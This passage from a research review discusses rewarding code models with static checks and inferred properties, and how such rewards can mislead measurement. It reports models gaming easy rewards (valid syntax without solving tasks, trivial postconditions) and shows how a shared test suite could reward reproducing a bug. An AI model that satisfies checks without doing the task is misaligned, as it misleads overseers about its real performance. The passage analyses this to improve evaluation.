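Static checks did at least as well as tests for three of the four models, although the difference for Seed-Coder was negligible. They also cut training time by up to half for some models, because the trainer didn't have to run the programs. So a reward for satisfying a general rule can improve test scores even if it doesn't use expected outputs.

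Rewarding a model for meeting a rule that is easy to satisfy can also make its code less correct. Rewarding DiffuCoder only for valid syntax lowered its HumanEval score from 65.2% to 49.4%. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to write valid syntax without solving the task, much as Yan and colleagues' models learned to write trivial postconditions.

The study reports only pass@1. It doesn't count static-check warnings in the trained models' programs, so it can't show whether rewarding clean checks led to fewer warnings on new problems.

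### When one test suite does everything

A model's violation count could reach zero without its code getting better if researchers infer properties from the runs in a test suite, reward the model for satisfying them, and then use the same suite to count violations.

The buggy and corrected versions of `largest` return the same results on the tests `[3, 1, 4]`, `[2]` and `[4, 1]`. Both versions satisfy the property "the result is in the list" and the spurious property "the result is at least 0", so both would earn the full reward and have a violation rate of zero.

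Adding the input `[-5, -2]` separates the two functions, but the count can still be wrong if the properties come from the buggy code:

| Source of the properties | Scored on | Broken by the buggy function | Broken by the corrected function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code, three tests | The same three tests | None | None |
| Buggy code, three tests | All four inputs | In the list | At least 0 |
| Buggy code, all four inputs | All four inputs | None | At least 0 |
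| Task description | All four inputs | In the list | None |

In the third row, the buggy function has a perfect score and the corrected one does not. Training on this signal would lower the measured violation rate by teaching the model to reproduce the bug.

Repair has the same risk. If the public tests contain only positive numbers, He and colleagues' filter would keep the property "the result is at least 0". The model would then get feedback to change a correct function that returns -5 on `[-5]`. Their method takes its properties from the task description, which makes this mistake less likely.

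The properties used to score generated code should come from a source other than that code, even when the test inputs are new. They should also differ from the properties used in the reward, and the problems should be new to the model. Otherwise, the model may learn to satisfy particular checks or remember particular answers without becoming less likely to violate other properties.

### The missing measurement

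A limited search found no study that trains a model on traces or inferred invariants and then counts how often its new programs violate properties kept out of training. The studies found therefore don't show whether such training reduces these violations, though a relevant study may exist.

The training studies didn't measure property violations. CodeRL+, for example, improved test scores, but violations could have risen or fallen at the same time. The work of Ma and colleagues on verified programs comes closer to measuring them, because a program that a sound verifier accepts can't violate its contract. But their share of verified programs rose partly because the proofs improved, so the increase doesn't show how many violations were avoided.

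Researchers could test the effect directly by training two copies of the same model on equal amounts of data, one with traces or inferred properties and one without. Both models would write programs for new problems, and researchers would check the programs that pass the tests against independent properties on new inputs. They would need a large set of problems to detect a modest improvement. With 1,000 passing programs from each model, a fall in the violation rate from 10% to 7% would be about 2.4 standard errors. On HumanEval's 164 problems, the same fall would be only about one standard error, even if every program passed the tests.
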